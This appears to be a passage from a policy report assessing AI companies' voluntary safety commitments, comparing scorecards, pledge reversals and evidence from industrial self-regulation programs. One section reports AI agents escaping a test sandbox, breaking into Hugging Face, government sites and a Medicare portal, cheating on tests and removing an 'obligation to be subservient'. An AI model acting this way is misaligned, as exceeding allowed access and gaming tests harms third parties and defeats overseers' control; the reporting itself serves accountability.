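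The table compares the index grades of the American companies with their scores on the 2023 commitments. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | 2023 commitments, end of 2024 | Index, 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C | C+ | C+ |
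| OpenAI | 83% | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | D+ or lower | D | F |

Both scorecards rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, but they differ on which company comes first. Only four companies appear on both. The index omits Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so Nvidia, which signed the 2026 accord, has only one score here, 50% on the 2023 commitments.

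The results differ most for Meta, which earned two thirds of the points on the 2023 commitments and an F in the 2024 index. Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues asked whether Meta had documented a step toward each promise, while the institute's panel asked whether Meta's safety work was good enough. A newspaper could call Meta a fairly reliable signatory or a reckless one, depending on which result it cited.

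The two teams also handle missing evidence differently. The Future of Life Institute does not score spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues give a zero when they find no documents. Leaving the spending out is fairer to a company with good reasons not to disclose it, but a company with terrible security loses no points. The institute also says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

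Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. Of the 37 indicators, one rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another rewards them for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. A company that was careful about safety but disagreed with the ban would lose credit. It is impossible to work out how much, because reviewers weigh the indicators as they like and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

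Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. A tracker that tests models directly gives that complaint only limited support. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Poor documentation doesn't explain that result. Mistral could still reply that testing a model on its own leaves out the controls its customers would add. Most of what companies have promised also concerns their own conduct rather than their models' behavior, so tests of this kind don't cover it.

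### Trackers of the Seoul pledges

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lists companies that signed later. These promises are easier to score than most of the 2023 commitments because a scorer can check whether a framework document exists.

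The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, published a tracker of the pledges in February 2025. According to its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most signers, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every component of the promise. This is a strict standard, which all 16 signers of the 2023 commitments would also fail, since none earned all 30 points.

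The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by June 2026. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not. The trackers show clearly which companies have published a framework, and a reader can check this in an afternoon, but judging whether a framework is any good takes much longer. The institute's reviewers complained that few of the published frameworks contain measurable thresholds, and that xAI's names nobody with the authority to decide.

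The agreement among trackers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow from one another. The institute takes both evidence and its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of the same frameworks. It also draws on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch for technical research. If one of these groups misreads a company's document, the mistake can appear in two scorecards and look like confirmation.

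### Whether a poor score changes anything

The Future of Life Institute intends its grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its summary of the 2026 edition. Its president, Max Tegmark, had been gentler about the 2024 edition, saying that the purpose was not to shame anybody. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited as evidence that more than half of the companies now answered it.

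The survey provides the clearest case of companies changing what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu had answered by July 2025. A year later, after the institute had publicly graded the companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered as well, while xAI stopped. Answering counts toward the grade, so the change suggests that the three new respondents care about their score. But filling in a questionnaire is a smaller step than testing a model for longer or delaying a release.

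Meta is the best candidate for a larger change prompted by the index. It rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Meta might have wanted a better grade, but it also faced new laws. The institute itself notes that Meta and four other companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. No public statement by Meta appears to credit the index. A bad grade was not enough to make xAI improve, as its grade fell from a D to an F even though it faced many of the same deadlines.

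The companies with the best grades had more to lose, but grades did not stop them from retreating either. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at certain danger points. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. Most headlines are about the ranking, so a company's lead is safe if its rivals retreat at the same time, even when the panel grades against an absolute standard.

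Frontier developers are also disclosing less, and independent tests do not always confirm what they report, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If low marks for silence hurt developers, they would have a reason to publish more. Disclosure might have fallen further without scorecards, but there is no sign that low marks carry a strong penalty.

One reason may be that few people look beyond a company's overall grade. The 2024 forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* observed that public discussion mostly sorted companies by whether they had a safety policy, and that people paid almost no attention to what the policies said or whether companies followed them. A company can improve its standing by publishing a policy, and it gets little extra credit for following it.

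Nobody has yet published a second round of scores on the 2023 commitments, so it is unknown whether Apple or Palantir responded to their poor scores. Repeating the exercise with the same 30 indicators would take fairly little work. Adding a few companies that never signed would provide the comparison group the first round lacked.

Scorecards may matter more because people can use them as evidence than because they embarrass companies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index, run by the group Ranking Digital Rights, that scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat users' rights. Kogen read the group's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy facts. A legislator drafting an audit law could use the AI scorecards in a similar way, to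 show which promises companies say little about. There does not yet appear to be a comparable study of who uses the AI scorecards, or for what.

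## Cases in which a promise was broken, dropped or doubted

A poor grade does an AI company little harm, but a scandal might do more. Since 2023, departing staff, watchdogs, reporters and a hacked company have exposed several episodes in which an AI company failed, or seemed to fail, to live up to what it had said. In most of them, the company had made its promise to the public rather than to the federal government. In the most damaging episodes, it is hard to find any promise that the company clearly broke.

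### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

On July 5, 2023, sixteen days before the White House announced the first commitments, OpenAI set up a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. This promise was not among the eight that OpenAI made to the White House.

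The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

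The wording gave OpenAI some leeway. The 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of the company's total, and the four years do not end until July 2027. But OpenAI dissolved the team it had promised to supply, so it can hardly argue that it still has time to keep the promise.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He did not say how much computing power the team had received. No official or large customer appears to have penalized OpenAI. Its clearest loss was Leike, who joined Anthropic within two weeks to do similar work.

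### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google told the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on each significant new model. On March 25, 2025, it gave paying subscribers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without publishing a report. Technology reporters soon noticed, and a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had tested the model for safety, and that a report would follow once the model was generally available.

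Google published a six-page model card on April 16, and critics complained that it contained little about safety test results. The report was three weeks late if "release" means the day customers could first use the model, but two months early if it means general availability in June, when Google dropped the experimental label. The 2023 text set no deadline. The critics used the first definition, which fits the purpose of the promise better because a model can do as much harm with an experimental label as without one. Even by that definition, Google delayed its report rather than refusing to publish it.

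In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking related promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. That November, it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model.

### Anthropic's web page and its scaling policy

In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from the safety section of its website. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI about six weeks earlier, so the removal looked like a concession to the new administration. Anthropic said it remained committed to the promises and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

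Anthropic broke no promise here, since none of the eight commitments required a company to display the list. A few days of unfavorable coverage were enough to bring a correction, though the correction required very little of the company.

In its September 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised the public that it would pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it would have to meet, excluding some attacks by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead.

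Anthropic announced this change itself. It had always said it might revise the policy, so it withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped the pledge as that point approached. In its place, the company promised regular risk reports, one of which METR reviewed.

The withdrawal brought criticism but no visible loss of business. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training by early September 2026, so the withdrawal did not settle what Anthropic would do in practice.

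### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, where they obtained limited private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened mainly because the models were trying to cheat on test questions by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

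Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. It suspected an AI agent but did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI dates its own alert to July 19 and announced its role on July 21. Reuters' sources said OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI security engineer told a conference that staff had not realized the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. These accounts differ on what alerted OpenAI, but in all of them Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did.

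OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the break-in. One of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks beforehand. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and brought it down. The leaders who handled that outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' behavior, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its newer system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, although it made that estimate knowing what had happened.

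OpenAI probably did not break a promise to the government. The 2023 commitments called for tests of hacking ability, which the company was running, and none of them prohibited an escape. The security promise covered unreleased model weights, and OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions no theft of weights. The case would be much clearer under the 2026 accord, which OpenAI signed ten weeks after admitting the breach, because the signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack other systems.

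The New York Times reported on September 29 that executives had ignored staff warnings, which made OpenAI's conduct look worse. OpenAI had already conceded in August that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the company's technical report in similar terms. But executives ignoring a warning is a different problem from a warning never reaching the right manager. OpenAI's remedy includes clearer rules on who can stop a test, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Such rules help when warnings get lost, but they help much less if executives want the tests to go faster.

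Meta and Anthropic both traced their incidents to a mistake by the same contractor, Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Irregular had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for safe testing. Outside testers can therefore introduce risks of their own, and one tester's mistake can affect every company that uses it.

### The pause that followed

OpenAI made the largest immediate sacrifice. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

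OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on August 28 and that the company had delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra and described it as the most capable model the company had widely deployed. OpenAI did pause, but only briefly, as the release came 44 days after the company admitted the breach.

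OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and because of early evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI's published framework classed that as a critical capability, so OpenAI might have delayed Astra even if Hugging Face had never noticed the breach.

Staff pressure is another possible cause of the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, which suggests that their leaders either agreed with it or did not want to be seen opposing their own researchers.

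Outside pressure did more to get information than to change plans. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for disclosure three days after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI published its full technical report a month later. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, released an independent investigation.

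Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for its logs on August 10. The company answered on August 31 without supplying them, and he called the response insufficient in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over records. Private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over the breach.

### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed late

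Other incidents were less serious than the Hugging Face breach but raised more doubts about OpenAI's openness. From mid-May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language forum about coding. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks before Reuters reported them in early September. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

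That explanation was weak, because the number of incidents also matters. Ten similar escapes point to a faulty system, but a reader who knows of only one may see it as a freak event. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces of agents on at least 12 more websites. In one case, agents had requested a single page of a university's news site tens of thousands of times, exposing someone's access key in a public log.

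OpenAI's silence fits badly with its 2023 promise to work toward sharing information about safety risks, but that promise is too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

**US government sites.** On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It said the agents had reached only public information and had not used SEC credentials or changed SEC data. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a website of the Education Department's civil rights office (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of any effect.

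Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites of five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and notifying organizations whose systems its models might have affected.

The federal government had more reason than most victims to penalize OpenAI, but it did not do so publicly. Four days after the disclosure, Trump hosted OpenAI's president at the White House to sign the accord. Officials may have considered the visits to public web pages trivial, and most of them probably were. They may also have preferred to deal with the problem through the accord.

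**The Australian Medicare portal.** In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it that month and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed so far (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

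Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that also showed delays and worries in Canberra, so OpenAI may not have caused the whole delay before the public heard. By November, Information Age was reporting that Australia planned a crackdown on AI.

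The strongest threat of regulation to follow any of these incidents came from Australia, which was not a party to OpenAI's 2023 commitments to the US government. OpenAI had also not promised to report breaches within a set time. Australia reacted more to the harm and the delay than to any broken pledge.

### OpenAI's published cases and the model it shelved

OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in mid-September. The first set, covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". By October 16 the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not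 discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

None of OpenAI's commitments to the US government required this much, and the company risked looking worse than rivals that published less. But OpenAI introduced the framework only after reporters and researchers had exposed incidents it had kept quiet. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". OpenAI still decides which incidents meet its threshold and when to publish them.

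On September 28, the day before the accord, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a finished model is a stronger signal than promising to be careful, because the company gives something up. OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, though, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and customers could keep using it. Outsiders also had only OpenAI's word for how far the new model fell short.

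### Looking for the penalty in the money

If customers and investors punish companies for such episodes, the punishment might show in the companies' valuations, which the table compares before and after. Most of the earlier figures come from funding rounds, but OpenAI's for early 2024 comes from press reports of an employee share sale. Basu gives the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money in September 2026.

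| Episode | Valuation before | Valuation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI breaks up its safety team, May 2024 | About $86 billion, early 2024 | $157 billion, October 2024 | Up 83% |
| Anthropic removes the 2023 commitments from its site and narrows its security standard, spring 2025 | $61.5 billion, March 2025 | $183 billion, September 2025 | Almost triple |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | $380 billion, February 2026 | More than $2 trillion, possible value after its share sale | More than five times |
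| OpenAI's agents break into other systems, summer 2026 | $852 billion, March 2026 | About $1.4 trillion, sought in September 2026 | Up 64% |

Every valuation rose, so none of these episodes came close to ruining a company. But investors were raising their estimates of the whole industry, so the increases don't rule out a penalty. Without the incidents, OpenAI might have sought $1.6 trillion, in which case they cost it $200 billion, or it might equally have sought the same $1.4 trillion.

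Comparing OpenAI with a rival does not solve the problem. If OpenAI's valuation had grown as fast as Anthropic's in 2026, it would have reached about $4.5 trillion by September, but the agents are not a plausible explanation for the $3.1 trillion shortfall. Anthropic had break-ins of its own that summer, and the two companies differed in their products, prices and revenue growth. An asking price in a private funding round also differs from an estimate of what public investors will pay.

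Usage figures have similar weaknesses. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. This suggests that customers were not deserting the company, but the new model had come out only days earlier, and its appeal could have hidden a loss of trust. Individuals who pay for a chatbot may also care less about a security breach than a bank or a hospital does.

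Anthropic's revenue also kept growing after it disclosed its break-ins, but one quarter is too short to show whether customers will penalize it. A business that wants to change suppliers may have to wait for a contract to expire, rewrite its software and retrain its staff. Some of the lost revenue could therefore come a year after the scandal, when other causes will also have affected revenue.

Economists often measure reputational losses by how a company's share price moves, compared with the rest of the market, on the day bad news breaks. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held throughout these episodes, so they had no public share price. Google's parent, Alphabet, was publicly traded, but Google's missing report was a small story about one product, and it coincided with the market turmoil over Trump's tariffs in April 2025.

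Other kinds of consequences can be traced with more confidence. OpenAI lost a respected researcher to a competitor in 2024. In 2026 it lost weeks of training on important models, and its breach in Australia added to the case for regulating the industry there. Even the training pause is only partly a reputational penalty, because stopping work to fix a problem sets a company back whether or not the public knows about the problem.

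A better test would track spending by individual business customers. If companies that handle sensitive data cut spending on OpenAI's models after July 2026 more than other customers did, but did not cut spending on rival models, lost trust would be the likely reason. OpenAI has the sales records to check this, but little reason to publish the result.

### The breaches that nobody found

These cases came to light because someone outside the company could see evidence of them, someone inside talked, or the company chose to announce them. Hugging Face had its own security staff, the German wiki kept a public edit history, and anyone could compare the current version of Anthropic's website with earlier ones.

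A company that skipped a promised test, or guarded unreleased model weights poorly, might leave no public trace. None of the cases concerns a theft of weights, which could mean that the companies guard them well or that nobody outside has learned of a failure. OpenAI appears most often, but it also publishes many of its own cases, and more reporters follow it than follow Nvidia. The number of cases is therefore weak evidence of which company breaks its promises most.

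The method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from a company's records. Suppose the company recorded 20 incidents and outside researchers, working separately, found 12, of which only six were also in the company's records. The company therefore caught half of the incidents the researchers found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 40.

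Transluce and OpenAI have produced overlapping lists, so somebody could try this with real incidents. The estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that the two searches are independent. Transluce passed some of its findings to OpenAI, and both searches are likely to find the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones.

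## Studies of voluntary programs in other industries

Almost every leading AI developer has made safety promises to the government, so neither scorecards nor individual cases can show what the companies would have done without those promises. Pollution researchers had a comparison group, because in the 1990s some American manufacturers joined voluntary environmental programs while others in the same industries did not. Federal law required both groups to report each plant's toxic emissions publicly every year, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

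Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If members cut pollution by 10% and non-members by 5%, the program may have caused the difference, or companies that already planned to clean up may have been more likely to join. If companies instead join because they have trouble cleaning up and want help or cover, the comparison understates the program's effect. Economists call this problem self-selection, and much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how they deal with it.

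### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt them. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but let each company set its own target. Companies also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

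In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms belonged to the program, and by 1996, 160 did. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size and line of business.

On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 6% of the typical spread between firms each year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at how each firm changed over time, so they were cautious about concluding that the program did harm, though they were more confident that it had not helped.

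King and Lenox found a larger difference when they compared the years before and after the program began. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to companies that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution at those companies, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss that benefit.

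### Joining for cover

The members of Responsible Care were not the industry's cleanest companies. King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to belong if they polluted more than others in the same line of business, or if they worked in a dirtier line to begin with. Large firms and firms with familiar names also joined more often. (The researchers measured familiarity by asking business students which companies they recognized.)

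A dirty company can use membership as insurance, because if it has an accident, it can point to the program's codes as proof that it was following accepted practice. This works only while outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats the problem as adverse selection, in which a program attracts the members that most harm its reputation.

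There are also innocent explanations. Dirty companies have the most to learn from a program that shares good practice, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left in disgust. Whatever the reason, membership was a poor guide to which companies were clean. The same could be true of a signature on the 2026 accord, since signatories did not have to meet any standard to sign.

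### Better tests of Responsible Care

Other economists have questioned how much King and Lenox's data can show. King and Lenox estimated plant size partly from the yearly change in output that companies reported. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, companies reported this figure so inconsistently that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Also, few firms joined or left the program during the study, which makes it hard to measure how joining changed a firm.

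Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure may lead Dow to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then fall faster than those of similar plants outside the program, membership is a likely cause. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, because the pressure could then reduce emissions there even without membership.

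The early version of their study covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants outside the program. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to the others, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), extends the sample to 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count it in their review of the field among the studies that find voluntary programs counterproductive.

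Both teams mostly studied the program in the years before outsiders checked its members. In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added outside verification of a new security program (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification.

That change is the closest parallel to the external auditors in the 2026 accord, and the evidence on it is discouraging. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

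Certifiers may also have checked the wrong thing. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) points out that outsiders can see whether a member of a program like Responsible Care has set up a management system, but not how much pollution the system prevents. The accord's auditors will face the same difficulty, because their job is to confirm that a company's controls operate as intended.

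### The 33/50 program

In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency wrote to more than 8,000 companies, and about 1,300 agreed. Members did not have to accept individual targets and could drop out without penalty. To reward members, the EPA gave them certificates and named them in its reports.

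Publicity had already proved a good way to get promises. When a newspaper advertisement named large polluters in the 1980s, the most prominent of them went straight to the EPA and pledged to improve, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. This does not show that the program worked, because the agency measured progress from 1988 and so counted cuts that companies made in the three years before the program existed. It also counted cuts by companies that never joined.

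Researchers who compared members with non-members disagree about the effect:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and allowed for the fact that members chose to join. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases from 1991 to 1993. It also lowered members' current return on investment but raised investors' expectations of long-run profit.
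- Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose 197 parent companies had all joined. Some of these plants had also made their own commitments, and those plants did not cut their releases any more than the rest.
- Bi and Khanna, in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants, though the effect was weaker when they counted participation by company.

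These findings conflict less than they seem to. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants inside companies that had all promised to cut their releases. If head office ordered cuts everywhere, plants with and without their own commitments would improve together, and the comparison would show no difference. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against plant-level pledges than against the program as a whole. Bi and Khanna also included plants whose owners had never joined, which tests the program more fairly but makes self-selection a bigger concern.

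The fall in current returns suggests that companies did more than sign and collect a certificate, which would have cost them little. 33/50 probably caused some reductions, at least while it lasted. That makes it more promising than Responsible Care, perhaps because it had a numerical target and outsiders could look up each plant's releases.

McGuire and colleagues examined how companies reached that number. In a sample of about 12,000 plants, participation made plants 9% to 35% more likely to adopt methods of reducing pollution. The effect was strongest for treating waste after producing it, the method the EPA liked least. Participation also increased efforts to avoid producing waste at all, which the EPA wanted most, but that increase did not last beyond the program. The study counts a plant as using a method even if it treated a single pound of waste, so it shows which methods spread but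 not how much pollution each one prevented.

AI companies have a similar choice. A company that promises to stop its model from giving dangerous answers may add a filter that blocks them, which is quicker than training a model that cannot produce them. The filter may be good enough, but it does not help if someone steals the model's weights and runs the model without the filter.

### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

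The electricity industry created the Climate Challenge largely to prevent legislation. In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his officials were considering tradable limits on emissions. The next year, the utilities' trade groups signed a memorandum with the Energy Department. Each company that joined would set its own goal for 2000 and report its progress. Companies faced no penalty for missing their goals, and the department suggested that a successful voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

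Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities that produced 61% of US electricity. Sixty-two joined a voluntary program at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never, then used those estimates to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

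Members as a whole did no better than non-members. Early joiners did significantly better, while late joiners were no different from companies that stayed out.

The size of the early joiners' advantage is doubtful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1%, but in their worked example a typical utility's emissions fall by 70%, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. They seem to have divided that drop by five years to get 14.1%. Few utilities could replace most of their coal and gas plants that quickly. They also modeled the level of emissions instead of the change since joining, so some of the gap may have existed before the program. Their evidence that early and late joiners differed is stronger than their estimate of how much the program achieved.

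The two groups had different reasons to join. Early joiners operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They were also better known and more likely to belong to the trade association, and they had already spent more on pollution controls. They helped write the rules and could hope to get credit for work they had done.

Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the companies that never joined. By then, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, for example, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A late joiner could avoid this by signing, and with so many members already committed, its lack of effort was unlikely to attract attention.

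Early signers of the 2023 AI commitments also scored higher than later ones, though perhaps only because the promises suited their business better. Still, a developer that joins the 2026 accord after its rivals have faced most of the scrutiny should probably be checked more than they were.

### Nuclear inspections and the regulator behind them

Nuclear power offers a more encouraging case of self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, some of whom work for other utilities, visit each plant and grade how well its staff run it. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

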